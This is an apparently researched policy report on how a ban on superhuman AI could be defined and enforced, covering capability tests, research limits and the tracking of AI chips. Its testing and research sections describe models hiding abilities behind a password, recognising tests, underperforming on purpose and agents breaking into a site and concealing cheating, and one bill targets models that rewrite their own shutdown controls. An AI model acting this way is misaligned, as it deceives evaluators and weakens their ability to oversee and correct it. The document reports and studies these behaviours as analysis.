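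A court can judge whether someone has broken a ban on uses from evidence of what they did. For example, enforcing a ban on putting AI in charge of nuclear launch requires no theory of intelligence. But a ban on uses works only while people control the system and obey the law. Many supporters of hard limits fear a system that nobody controls, so for them such a ban can only be a supplement.

AI companies have gone further than legislators in defining degrees of ability, because their safety frameworks set capability thresholds that trigger extra precautions. OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework deals with the textbook problem by naming a baseline. A model reaches the "High" level in biology if it gives novices meaningful help in creating a known threat, compared with what they could do with the tools available in 2021. For AI research, one sign of the higher "Critical" level is a generation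 of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. A drafter could replace "greatly accelerate" with a similar threshold. Whether a system had crossed it would still be hard to measure, but experts who disagreed would at least be applying the same definition.

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, revised in September 2025, uses "Critical Capability Levels" for a similar purpose in areas including cyberattacks, biological weapons and harmful manipulation. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy originally tied each level of ability to safeguards that had to be in place before the company went further.

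These thresholds have changed how companies release models. In May 2025 Anthropic put Claude Opus 4 under stricter security and tighter controls on weapons-related answers because it could not rule out that the model had crossed the relevant threshold. This rule places the burden of proof on the developer, who must apply the safeguards unless it can show that the model lacks the ability. A legislature could adopt the same rule for a ban, but it would then forbid many harmless models because their developers could not prove that the ability was absent.

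The companies' promises to stop have fared worse, weakening under competition. Bernie Sanders's Senate office quotes three of them. Anthropic said in 2023 that if its safeguards fell behind its models, it would "pause the scaling", put off releasing new models, or both. In 2025 Meta said it would "stop development" in comparable circumstances, and OpenAI said it would "halt further development". The sponsors of the ban say that none of the three companies took meaningful steps to back up these words, but that judgement is partisan and undervalues the companies' safeguards.

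OpenAI's 2025 framework lets the company relax its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable protections, subject to conditions that include disclosing the change publicly. Google DeepMind's framework ties the value of its measures to whether other developers adopt similar ones. Anthropic moved furthest from its original position in February 2026, when it replaced its promise to pause on its own with a policy that separates what it will do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry. It argued that if careful developers stopped while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace.

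This is an argument for a law, since a legal limit would bind the rivals as well. Casar makes the same point, telling reporters that voluntary commitments that depend on a company's own tolerance for risk are "not how this works in any other industry". But the companies' reasoning applies equally to countries, and a national ban doesn't bind foreign laboratories.

### How capability tests go wrong

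Even if the drafters settle on good definitions, regulators still have to measure the abilities. It is much easier to show that a model can do something than to show that it cannot. A model that fails a test may lack the ability, or the tester may have given it poor instructions, too little time or the wrong software tools.

ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive puzzles whose rules the player has to discover, shows how large this effect can be. In November 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% using a setup adapted to OpenAI's models, in a run verified by ARC Prize, the organisation behind the test. The same model scored 70.3% on the standard setup. If a law had forbidden systems that scored above 80%, Astra's legality would have depended on which setup the examiner used.

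To find out the most a model can do, a regulator therefore has to try hard to bring it out, which may include further training. Greenblatt and colleagues tested this approach in 2024 by training models to hide an ability unless the prompt contained a password. Fine-tuning on a few good demonstrations was often enough to recover the ability without the password. Fine-tuning was less reliable when the demonstrations were poor, which is worrying for a ban on superhuman abilities because nobody can demonstrate them.

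The model may also recognise the test. In a 2025 study, Needham and colleagues gave models transcripts of tests and of real use, drawn from 61 datasets, and asked them to tell the two apart. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83 and the human comparison group 0.92. A model that recognises a test won't necessarily cheat on it, but one that behaves differently when watched could pass a test of its behaviour and act otherwise in use. A model that had some reason to appear weak could also answer badly on purpose, and the examiner couldn't tell from the low score whether it really lacked the ability.

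Even an accurate result can go out of date without any change to the model's weights. Davidson and colleagues (2023) reviewed ways to improve a finished model, such as giving it tools, better prompts or a program that lets it work in many steps. They found that most improved the relevant benchmark score as much as training with at least five times more compute, and some as much as training with over twenty times more. A regulator could therefore clear a model and find months later that outsiders had built software that took it over the limit. The sponsors' summary of the Sanders–Casar bill addressed this by including systems that "can easily be modified" to reach the forbidden level, but this wording requires the developer to predict what modifications other people will devise.

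Tests can also stop being useful as models improve. When ARC-AGI-3 came out in March 2026, people could solve all of its environments and the leading models scored under 1%. Eight months later, Astra got its perfect score. A law that used the test to measure superhuman ability would have gone from a wide margin to none in that time. Astra's result also shows why the change from "match or exceed" to "exceed" matters. If humans can complete the whole test too, a perfect score proves only that a model has matched them. Proving that a model exceeds humans requires tasks that people can't do, and examiners may struggle to check the answers to those.

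MIRI's objection that testing a finished model comes too late also applies to a ban on development. Regulators could require tests during training instead. Anthropic's 2023 policy called for them at every fourfold increase in effective compute, which counts better methods as well as more chips, and set the warning threshold some way below the dangerous level. This can work if abilities improve smoothly between tests, but regulators would still need to measure compute to decide when to test.

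### What the errors cost

Suppose a regulator tests 100 models, 5 of which exceed the limit. The test catches 80% of those 5 and wrongly flags 10% of the other 95. It therefore catches 4 dangerous models, misses 1, and flags 9 or 10 harmless ones. The regulator blocks 13 or 14 models, of which only about 4 are over the limit. Although the test is right about roughly nine models in ten, a model that it flags is more likely to be harmless than dangerous, because there are so many more harmless models.

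A second test can reduce one kind of error while increasing the other. The figures below assume that the second test is as accurate as the first and that the two tests' errors are independent.

| Rule for blocking a model | Dangerous models missed, of 5 | Harmless models blocked, of 95 | Share of blocked models that are dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|
| One test flags it | 1 | 9.5 | 30% |
| Both tests flag it | 1.8 | about 1 | 77% |
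| Either test flags it | 0.2 | about 18 | 21% |

The table assumes that the two tests are independent, but a model that recognises one may well recognise the other. In that case, the second test adds much less than the table shows.

Supporters of a ban worry most about failing to block a dangerous model. Swante Scholz, a Google DeepMind engineer who endorsed the Sanders–Casar bill in a personal capacity, considers "an existential catastrophe for humanity" the most likely outcome of the present course, according to Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026). Anyone who believes that will worry little about nine or ten wrongly blocked models. Opponents worry about those models because people would lose medicines and other benefits, and engineers might go to prison for building them. Others share the sponsors' fear but doubt that their bill is the right response. Brendan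 Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, praised the sponsors for taking superintelligence seriously but called for "a more measured approach".

The example shows how differently the two sides have to weigh the harms before they disagree about a particular rule. With one test, the regulator stops 4 dangerous models and blocks 9.5 harmless ones. That is worthwhile if releasing a dangerous model does more than about 2.4 times as much harm as blocking a harmless one. Many opponents of the Act would probably accept that it does. Moving from one test to the rule that either test is enough stops another 0.8 dangerous models and blocks 8.6 more harmless ones, so the harm has to be nearly 11 times as great to justify the change. For someone who expects human extinction, any such ratio is easily met, and the remaining question is whether the definition picks out models that could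 cause it.

The balance between false alarms and missed models also shifts as AI improves. If 50 of the 100 models were over the limit, the same test would catch 40, miss 10 and wrongly flag 5. The regulator would then be letting ten dangerous models through, which is a bigger problem than the five false alarms. A test that looks too strict in the early years of a limit may be too weak later, even if its accuracy doesn't change.

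Developers will also respond to the test. If a company can adjust and resubmit a blocked model, and each version of a dangerous model has an independent 20% chance of passing, the model has a 67% chance of passing within five attempts. The regulator would need to limit resubmissions or demand evidence that the developer had removed the dangerous ability rather than hidden it.

A flag that is right 30% of the time can justify holding a model back for closer study, but it falls far short of the proof beyond reasonable doubt that a criminal conviction requires. A developer who ignored the flag might still be reckless, since 30% is a substantial risk. The case is harder when the developer's model passed. In the example, about 1.2% of the models that pass are over the limit, and a prosecutor could argue that even this risk is unjustifiable when the possible harm is the destruction of humanity.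 A statute could protect from such a prosecution any developer who passed an approved test in good faith and reported later changes to the model, while still letting the regulator withdraw the model if new evidence appeared.

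## Restricting research and the use of AI to build AI

A compute ceiling becomes less effective as researchers find better training methods. Scher and colleagues, who want their agreement to last for decades if necessary, concede that restricting research is "normally a bad idea" but see no way to avoid it.

Scher and colleagues name three risks. One is that efficiency keeps improving, which they estimate happens at a rate of threefold a year. If this continued, inspectors would eventually have to monitor ordinary home computers. The researchers doubt that this is possible and think it would be wrong in any case.

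Another risk is a sudden gain in efficiency. By one estimate, the transformer alone cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2. If efficiency normally improves threefold a year, that is about 1.8 years of progress in a single step. Regulators can plan for steady gains by lowering the compute ceiling, but they might learn of a sudden gain only after someone had used it.

The remaining risk is that someone builds a capable system without deep learning, the method of training large neural networks that today's leading models depend on. Alternatives include systems modelled on the wiring of the brain and older, rule-based AI. Scher and colleagues expect such methods to need far less compute, so a compute ceiling might not restrict them at all.

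A research ban would work best against steady gains, because many of them come from large companies that mostly obey the law. It would work least well against new approaches outside deep learning. Scher and colleagues admit that developing one might take only a few researchers and commonly available hardware.

### What the draft would ban

The 2025 draft restricts four kinds of work:

- methods for training general-purpose models that would significantly raise their abilities or dramatically reduce the compute they need
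- ways to train models on chips scattered outside monitored sites, or to get around the compute thresholds
- advances in manufacturing AI chips
- designs for faster or more efficient AI chips

An international office would sort this work into "controlled" research, which could continue under monitoring, and "prohibited" research. Governments would also have to stop people from funding, teaching or publishing prohibited research. Work on particular applications, such as drug discovery, climate modelling or medical diagnosis, would stay legal if it didn't advance general abilities.

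The words "significantly" and "dramatically" could exempt small improvements from the ban. About 23 improvements of 5% each compound to a threefold gain, yet nobody would call any one of them dramatic. The commentary on the draft says that the ban must cover all research that might make training more efficient. That would cover the small improvements, but also a lot of routine engineering.

The exemption for applications has the opposite problem. "Attention Is All You Need", the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, tested it mainly on translation between languages. A regulator could easily have classed the work as a translation project and exempted it. The international office could reclassify a line of research later, but by then the method might be public.

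### How inspectors would detect banned research

The draft's list of approved training methods helps enforce the research ban. Inspectors would check the code for every training run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, and an unfamiliar method would be evidence that someone had done restricted research.

This check would not cover smaller runs. In a year, an uninspected cluster of 16 H100s could complete about 500 runs of 10^21 FLOP in 8-bit arithmetic, or about 250 in 16-bit. That is enough to try many ideas, although the benefits of some methods appear only at larger scales. The list would therefore make it hard to use a discovery in a large model but would do less to prevent the discovery.

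The other checks concern people. American and Chinese officials would interview researchers who had worked on restricted topics or now worked on closely related ones, and the researchers' own governments could supervise the interviews. Officials would also track where these researchers worked and place auditors in organisations whose projects were hard to distinguish from banned ones. Whistleblowers would get anonymous channels and asylum for themselves and their families, and no confidentiality agreement could stop them from speaking.

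A government could also pay researchers to do other work. The International Science and Technology Center, founded in 1994, kept former Soviet nuclear scientists employed on peaceful work. A similar programme might suit AI researchers who lost their jobs because of the agreement.

Scher and colleagues think these checks are practical because "likely only thousands or tens of thousands" of people have the necessary skills. They counted 2,708 credited contributors across six leading models and rounded up to 5,000 to allow for companies that don't publish names. They also cite David Luan, then head of an Amazon AI laboratory, who would trust fewer than 150 people with the compute to develop a frontier model. About 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences.

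Five thousand is a reasonable estimate of the number of people who build frontier models at large companies. But the ban also has to cover anyone who could find a better method on a small cluster, including doctoral students and people who have left the field. Conference attendance is probably a better guide to the size of that group. The ban on chip research adds more people. Scher and colleagues estimate that the main hardware companies employ about a million people, of whom perhaps a few thousand are crucial.

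Two large governments could manage the interviews even at the higher count. Interviewing 5,000 people once a year would take 20 interviews each working day, and 70,000 people would take 280. Finding out whether someone was hiding a valuable idea would be much harder.

### The nuclear precedent and free speech

American law already restricts one field of research this way. Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, information about making nuclear weapons is secret by default, even if a private citizen works it out without access to government documents. Lawyers call such information "born secret". An official body decides what people may publish, and disclosing it without permission can lead to prison.

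The Supreme Court has never ruled on whether this is constitutional. In 1979 the government sued to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from publishing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. A judge blocked the article, but similar material appeared elsewhere and the government dropped the case. A ban on publishing AI methods would raise the same question about a much larger body of work. It would also affect computer code. A federal appeals court held in *Junger v. Daley* (2000) that the First Amendment protects code, although that protection is not absolute.

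A legislature could avoid part of this problem by regulating experiments and funding without restricting publication. Governments have more freedom to choose what research they pay for than to forbid people to write about it. But if publication stays legal, one person's discovery can reach everyone, including laboratories in countries that ignore the ban.

The nuclear comparison also makes AI research controls look more practical than they are. In 1946 most people who knew how to build a bomb had worked for a few governments, yet the Soviet Union tested one in 1949, with help from spies. Companies, universities and hobbyists already know how to train AI models. Nuclear secrecy has been more useful when combined with controls on uranium and plutonium, because a bomb design is little use without the material. AI research controls would similarly depend on chip controls, and would lose much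 of their value if someone found a method that needed few chips.

### What would happen to safety research

Research that makes AI safer often makes it more capable too. Nora Belrose, an AI researcher who argued in 2023 against a pause, considered safety and capability almost inseparable. One of Belrose's examples was training with human feedback, which made language models both safer and far more useful by turning them into assistants that follow instructions.

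The 2025 draft might have prohibited that method, since it significantly improved what general-purpose models could do for users. Scher and colleagues would let the technical body make exceptions for safety evaluations, and the "controlled" category could cover other safety work. Some of the research would then continue, but officials would have to judge which ideas were safe to pursue. Belrose predicted that such approvals would slow safety research substantially, as drug regulation slows medical research.

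Belrose also argued that alignment research, the effort to make AI systems do what people intend, would stagnate without new models, because researchers learn by trying ideas on real systems and correcting what goes wrong. A pause would return them to the conditions before GPT-3 came out in 2020, when they had no general-purpose model to experiment on and produced mostly theory, little of which Belrose thought had proved useful.

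The comparison with the years before 2020 is weaker than it looks, because researchers under a ban would still have the existing models. In 2023 the latest of these was GPT-4, which Belrose regarded as already fairly well aligned. Researchers in 2026 would have plenty to study, since they have systems like the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face and tried to hide their cheating. The draft would also let researchers retrain existing models with up to 10^23 FLOP each.

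Belrose's argument is stronger for failures that appear only in more capable systems. Scher and colleagues also expect the hardest problems to appear in those systems, but they think humanity might not survive to correct them. Belrose expected each generation of models to be only modestly more capable than the last, which would leave time to find and fix its faults. People who share that expectation have good reason to fear a research ban. Experimenting on a new generation is much harder to defend if it could be vastly more capable than the one before.

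### When AI does the research

Interviews and whistleblower schemes depend on people doing the research. Scher and colleagues noted in 2025 that it is much easier to check whether someone is training a new model than whether an existing one is doing AI research. They could largely set this difficulty aside because the models of August 2025 did not seem capable of contributing much to such research.

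That assumption is now out of date. *When AI builds itself* (Anthropic Institute, June 2026) reports that, as of May, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code Anthropic merged into its codebase, up from the low single digits before February 2025. The figure counts lines of production code, so it is weak evidence of who had the ideas. Anthropic's typical engineer also merged eight times as much code a day as in 2024, but the company thinks this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

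Anthropic tested Claude's judgement separately, using sessions from January to March 2026 in which its researchers had worked with Claude on open-ended problems, such as finding out why a training run kept crashing. It chose 129 moments when the researcher had taken an unhelpful detour, showed a model only the work up to that point and asked what it would do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session turned out, then compared the model's suggestion with the researcher's choice. It preferred the model's suggestion 51% of the time for Opus 4.5, the best model of November 2025, and 64% of the time for Mythos Preview, in April 2026.

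This test favours the model, because Anthropic selected moments when the human had room to improve. On 127 other moments when the human's move was already strong, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. If that rate applies to Mythos Preview, the model would match the researchers overall only if about two-thirds of their decisions left room to improve. The sample is also small, so chance alone could move the 64% by about eight percentage points either way.

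Anthropic's researchers therefore probably still choose better than Claude in general, but Claude can do much of the work that follows. In April 2026 Anthropic described a project on whether a weak AI model can supervise a stronger one. Two researchers spent about a week on it and closed 23% of the gap between the weak supervisor's own performance and the best the strong model could do. Claude agents closed 97%, using 800 hours of combined work and about $18,000 of compute. People had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result did not transfer cleanly to full-scale models.

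METR's outside estimate, that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as before, points in the same direction but is imprecise. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the figure ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 if METR includes other companies' models. METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the acceleration to AI assistance. It spent 11 weeks on the work and saw internal data, but outsiders can't fully check its reasoning because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

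Automation weakens a research ban because fewer people need to know about a secret project. Suppose that each member of staff has an independent 1% chance of reporting the project in a given year. The chance that at least one of them reports it that year is over 99% with 500 staff, but under 10% with 10 staff directing AI agents. Interviews with staff also become less likely to expose the project, and the number of skilled researchers in a country no longer shows how much research it could do.

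AI agents are in one respect easier to control than people, who can work out a new training method with pencil and paper. An agent needs chips to run, and its operator can record everything it writes. A government could require laboratories to keep those records and show them to auditors. This would help at declared sites, but not against someone running a capable open model on an uninspected cluster.

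### A ban on recursive self-improvement

Representative Greg Casar wants to ban recursive self-improvement (RSI), in which AI repeatedly designs and builds better AI. He posted "Ban RSI" on 6 November 2026, the day after METR published its estimate. Reason reports that he later called a "skinny bill" on the subject "a really important priority" for the next Congress and thought it might win Republican support.

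When an interviewer asked how the ban would work, Casar pointed to the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. But that bill uses the term "recursive self-improvement" only once and does not define it. Its closest provision bans systems that can "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research, which is broad enough to cover models already in use. A pared-down bill that borrowed this wording would be just as broad on this point.

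Representative Ro Khanna has planned a bill with a similar aim, the Human Control Over AI Act. *'Civilizational extinction risk'* (Stan, 2026) reports that the bill would forbid recursive self-improvement and any model that rewrites its basic goals or shutdown controls without human involvement. The ban would last until federal safeguards existed and a new agency approved the activity. Independent auditors inside every frontier laboratory would report to that agency. They could check a laboratory's records to see whether a model had altered its shutdown controls, but they would need a definition of self-improvement before they could check for it.

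Anthropic's definition is a system that can design and develop its own successor fully autonomously, and the company says it doesn't yet have one. A law could use that definition or a stricter one, and the choice would determine whether Anthropic was already breaking the law.

| What the law forbids | Would it cover Anthropic in 2026? | How a laboratory could avoid it |
|---|---|---|
| AI builds its successor with no human involvement | No | Keep one person to approve each step |
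| AI writes more than half of a laboratory's code | Yes | Change which code counts |
| AI more than doubles the speed of research | Unclear | Choose favourable benchmarks |
| AI starts a large training run without a named person's approval | Probably not | Have someone approve runs without reading the plans |

A limit on AI-written code would be a poor choice. It would forbid harmless work, such as the more than 800 fixes that Claude made in April 2026 to reduce a class of software errors, while allowing a laboratory to hand the important decisions to AI and have people type the code. The share of code written by AI is also hard to measure because it depends on what is counted. Anthropic's leaders have publicly said that Claude writes 90% or more of the company's code, but their figure includes scripts and experiments that the 80% figure leaves out.

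Requiring a named person's approval would be easier to enforce, since computer records can show what started a training run and who signed for it. But the signature could become a formality. Human review of code is already a bottleneck at Anthropic, and a person approving hundreds of AI-designed changes a day will not understand them all. The law could require the approver to explain the main changes to an auditor, and hold that person responsible for a false explanation.

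Even a strict approval rule would not limit the speed of AI research. A laboratory could keep a competent person in charge of every training run and still advance several times faster than it does now. If legislators fear the speed as well as the loss of human control, they need another rule, such as a wait between models, which Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei has proposed, or a cap on the compute that a laboratory may use for experiments. A cap would apply equally to research by people and by AI, so inspectors would not have to determine which of them had written the code. But they would have to distinguish experiments from serving customers, which often runs on the same chips.

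## Locating AI chips and checking what they run

Inspectors can enforce a compute ceiling only if they know where AI chips are and what they are running. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), from the Existential Risk Observatory, divides this job into three tasks. Governments must ensure that new chips go only to monitored sites, find chips that are already elsewhere, and prevent forbidden work at the monitored sites. Most of the eight proposals Koopmanschap and Barten compared concentrate on the monitored sites. But as dangerous models need less compute, the search for hidden chips is likely to fail first.

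### Counting new chips at the factory

New chips are the easiest to track because so few companies can make them. The UN Scientific Advisory Board estimates that TSMC of Taiwan manufactures about 90% of the world's most advanced AI chips. TSMC also dominates the packaging step that joins a processor to its memory. Only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make the fast memory these chips need, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) estimates that fewer than 20 factories produce cutting-edge AI chips.

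Inspectors at those factories could record each chip as it leaves the production line and follow it through testing and packaging to a monitored data centre. Owners would then register where their chips are and report any sale. Al Ramiah and colleagues would also cap the number of chips that factories may produce. The 2025 draft treaty would require a factory to stop production if inspectors could not track its output. Barnett notes that new ways of making chips have historically taken decades to mature, so a secret factory is unlikely to replace the lost production soon.

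A correct count of chips doesn't show who ends up with them. *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, relays an allegation that China's Huawei obtained more than 2 million chips from TSMC through front companies. An inspector at the factory could have counted every chip and still recorded the wrong customer. Chip sellers would therefore have to find out who controls each buyer, much as banks do to prevent money laundering.

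### Finding the chips already sold

The search for existing chips would start from a partial list. Epoch AI has traced about 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the company that owns them. It attributes another 1.12 million to China without naming the owners. The remaining 3.36 million belong to smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think that investigators could trace many of these too, which would leave on the order of a million chips unaccounted for.

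A million H100s running at half speed could repeat the training of GPT-6 Astra in about three weeks. The missing chips are probably spread among many owners, so this is a rough upper limit on what a hidden project could do.

Investigators may know who owns a chip but not where it is. Epoch AI used permits, company documents and satellite images to identify large data centres, but the ones it found hold only 15% of the chips. Much of the shortfall is due to gaps in public sources, because most of the world's AI computing power is in relatively few large data centres, according to Barnett. A government could order owners to declare their chips, and most large companies would probably comply, but chips that owners did not declare would be harder to find.

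Koopmanschap and Barten define a method's "enforcement breaking point" as the amount of compute, or the size of cluster, below which the method no longer finds or prevents violations. Satellite images are the clearest example, because they can show a cluster's cooling equipment. A cluster of 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts and turns nearly all of it into heat, which usually requires cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers. The building may cover only 2,000 square metres, and few ordinary buildings of that size have such equipment.

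Small clusters are hard to identify in satellite images because their cooling equipment can look ordinary. A cluster of 1,000 H100s can use the same kind of air-cooled units as a hospital or supermarket, and a cluster of 100 fits into a 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning. In one test, a program for finding data centres in satellite images found all of those above 10 megawatts but missed all four of the smaller ones. The lower limit for detection by satellite is therefore around 10,000 H100s, but this figure rests on a single public study, and intelligence agencies may be able to detect smaller clusters.

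Whether finding clusters of 10,000 H100s is enough depends on the ceiling. At half speed, a cluster of that size would reach the 2025 draft's ceiling of 10^24 FLOP in a little over two days, and a cluster of 1,000 would take 23 days. In a year, 10,000 H100s could perform about 1.6 × 10^26 FLOP at that speed. Satellite images could therefore help enforce a ceiling of about 10^26 FLOP, but enforcing a ceiling of 10^24 FLOP would require other ways to find much smaller clusters.

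Small clusters are also hard to identify from electricity records. A 2023 study estimated that there were between 335 and 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts worldwide, few enough that inspectors could plausibly visit them all. It also estimated that between 10,000 and 30,000 data centres draw more than 0.1 megawatts, roughly what 100 H100s need. A load of that size looks much like that of an ordinary business, and there are millions of those.

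All these figures assume that nobody is trying to hide the site. If a government is doing so, Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out hidden clusters of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s, though they think the largest would be difficult to conceal. Hiding a site also creates a risk of leaks. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, point out that an unusual building needs specialised contractors, any of whom might talk. An electrician's report could expose a site that satellites had missed.

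If governments tracked all new chips, they would need to do this search thoroughly only once, when the agreement began, because any stock they missed could not grow. But if some new chips kept escaping tracking, governments would have to keep searching.

### Smuggled chips, smaller countries and military sites

US export controls on advanced chips show how hard it is to keep restricted chips out of China. Nobody has established how many have reached the country, and EconoTimes' *Nvidia Chip Smuggling Suspicions Spur Call for Tighter US Export Controls* reports that the scale of the shipments was still unknown after Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, testified to Congress.

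A headline in Wccftech's *The US Could Tackle NVIDIA AI Chip Smuggling To China* refers to an allegation that the server maker Supermicro smuggled $2.5 billion of Nvidia chips to China. $2.5 billion would buy about 80,000 H100s at their 2025 price. Even if the true number were a tenth of that, a hidden cluster of 8,000 H100s could exceed the draft treaty's ceiling in less than three days.

Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* explains that the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which enforces the controls, has had too few resources to follow chips through many companies and countries. Its leaders' conduct is also in dispute. CBS News' *Lutnick, deputies impeded probes into Nvidia chip smuggling, insiders say* reports claims that smuggling cases "died inside Commerce" and that the department's investigators turned to the FBI.

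In November 2026, 15 national security and AI policy specialists asked the Justice Department to investigate whether Nvidia kept selling to customers after it had evidence that those customers were diverting chips (*DOJ urged to investigate Nvidia over China chip smuggling*, 2026). Mollenkamp (2026), in *Calls for Nvidia probes, new chip export limits intensify*, reports that lawmakers also want more oversight of how the Commerce Department handles export policy.

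Senator Warner's office announced in May that the Senate had unanimously passed a bill to reward people who report illegal chip exports (*Warner, Rounds Legislation to Prevent Smuggling of American Semiconductors into China*, 2026). Such a programme could also help enforce a hard limit, because smuggled chips often leave no formal records and an insider may be the only good source of information.

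Lawful sales also make a limit harder to enforce. Most AI chips are in American data centres, but Barnett warns that the number in smaller countries is growing rapidly. If any of those countries stayed out of an agreement or refused inspectors, a developer could rent chips there. Governments that expected a ban might stockpile chips before it began.

Military sites may be the hardest to check. A government that has AI chips at a secret base may refuse to let rivals count them, and one that has none there still has to prove it. Satellite images, power supplies and purchase records could provide some evidence without an inspection, but Barnett expects these methods to solve only part of the problem. Negotiators would have to choose between admitting foreign inspectors to a few sensitive sites and accepting that each side might have some hidden capacity.

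### Checking a chip's location from a distance

A chip could also report its own location. A server at a known place sends the chip a message and measures how long the reply takes. Because no signal travels faster than light, a chip that replies within 10 milliseconds must be within 1,500 kilometres of the server. Using several servers can narrow the area enough to show that a chip is in Texas rather than China, but not enough to identify the building. A slow reply doesn't prove that the chip is far away, since an ordinary network delay could be the cause.

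The method works on existing hardware, and developers have demonstrated it on Nvidia's H100, according to *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* (Dorsey, 2026). The server recognises the chip by a secret key stored inside it, so if somebody extracted the key, another device could answer in the chip's place. Scher and Thiergart doubted in 2024 that existing chips protect their keys well enough against the most capable governments, and expected better-protected chips to take at least two more years. The check is therefore more useful today against smugglers than against a rival state.

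The Chip Security Act would make location checks, or a substitute for them, part of American law. Senator Tom Cotton introduced it in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a version in March 2026. In July, *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (Office of Senator Banks, 2026) reported that the Senate's annual defence bill would include it. By mid-November negotiators were still considering it, and Rehman expected the final text in December (*Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, 2026).

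The committee's version would give the Commerce Department up to a year to require a "chip security mechanism" on exported chips. The House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025) lists location checks by server, but also periodic inspections, certification by an American company that controls the chips, and other methods that the department approves. Rehman points out that any one of these methods would be enough and that "periodic" inspections need not be random or unannounced. An owner who knows the inspection date can move chips beforehand.

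The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, publicly called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. But Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) relays an interview in which Representative Bill Foster, one of the bill's sponsors, said Nvidia's representatives had told him they could do it. Foster had nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment.

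The Center for Cybersecurity Policy objects that location checks would create new security weaknesses in American chips. In reply, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* quotes a clause under which the bill does not require any mechanism that might hinder a chip, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". The clause largely answers the fear that a foreign power could use location checks to disable American chips, but not the more ordinary worry that any added software may contain mistakes.

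The same clause makes the Act less useful for enforcing a hard limit. Barnett wants new chips to stop working unless they can securely confirm where they are, because a chip that only stops replying to location checks can still train a model. The Act would not require this shutdown. It would also leave out chips that stay in the United States and chips that Chinese companies design and make in China, and a treaty would have to cover both. The Act could still give regulators experience with location checks before they had to rely on them to check on another government.

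### Gathering the chips at known sites

After inspectors found the chips, the 2025 draft would require their owners to move them to declared and monitored data centres, with an exemption for clusters below the 16-chip limit. A company could still own its chips and use them over the internet, as cloud customers already do. Barnett suggests that governments could start now by restricting purchases by small buyers and encouraging them to rent instead. Fewer sites would need fewer inspectors, and as a last resort a site's operator could cut the power to all its chips from one place.

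Inspectors could check for missing chips by examining a random sample. If a site declares 100,000 chips but has secretly removed 1% of them, inspectors who ask to see 300 chips chosen at random from the list have a 95% chance of finding at least one missing. If the site has removed only 0.1%, the chance falls to 26%, and inspectors would need to check about 3,000 chips to raise it back to 95%. Cameras and exit checks would help between visits. Scher and Thiergart think governments could begin this kind of inspection almost immediately if they were willing to admit inspectors.

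Distributed training, in which chips in several places work on the same model and exchange results over long distances, weakens any rule based on the size of a site. It is usually less efficient than training in one data centre, but Barnett notes that frontier companies and smaller groups keep publishing improvements. Four clusters of 16 H100s, each small enough to escape inspection, could together reach the draft treaty's ceiling in about a year if they lost no efficiency.

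A drafter can reduce this problem by counting all the chips that one owner controls, wherever they are, as Baker and colleagues do in their definition of a cluster. But this rule would not catch several owners who secretly cooperate. Barnett suggests limiting the total memory of an uninspected cluster, lowering the permitted number of chips, or asking internet providers to look for the traffic that distributed training produces. Lower limits would mean inspecting many more people, and a capable government might disguise the traffic.

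Scher and Thiergart prefer tracking chips to searching for data centres, partly because a search for large buildings becomes less useful if small ones can do the same work. A chip that inspectors have followed since it left the factory stays on their list even if it is installed in a small building. If training ever became practical on thousands of ordinary home computers, tracking AI chips would not be enough either. Baker and colleagues think whistleblowers and intelligence agencies might still discover such a project, because it would probably involve many people.

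### Telling training from inference

The 2025 draft would let people keep using existing models, so inspectors would have to distinguish permitted inference from forbidden training on the same monitored chips. The most useful difference is how the chips communicate. During training, chips across the whole cluster constantly exchange updates to the model, whereas during inference a small group of chips can answer a user's question without the others and send out only a little text.

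One way to use this difference is to restrict the connections between chips. Scher and Thiergart describe groups of 128 chips with fast links inside each group and very slow links to the outside. The slow links could carry answers to users but not the updates that training across many groups requires. Inspectors would have to enter the building to check the cables, but they would not have to see any code. Scher and Thiergart think engineers could do this with minor changes to existing technology. The restriction would not prevent training within one group, though, and 128 H100s at half speed could reach 10^24 FLOP in about six months.

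Other methods compare what a company says it did with evidence of what its chips did. Baker and colleagues, most of them at the research organisation RAND, interviewed 18 specialists about how this might work between rival governments. In their scheme, a company declares its models, data and code in a form that keeps them secret. Inspectors then check that the declared work obeys the rules and that it left the chips no time for anything else.

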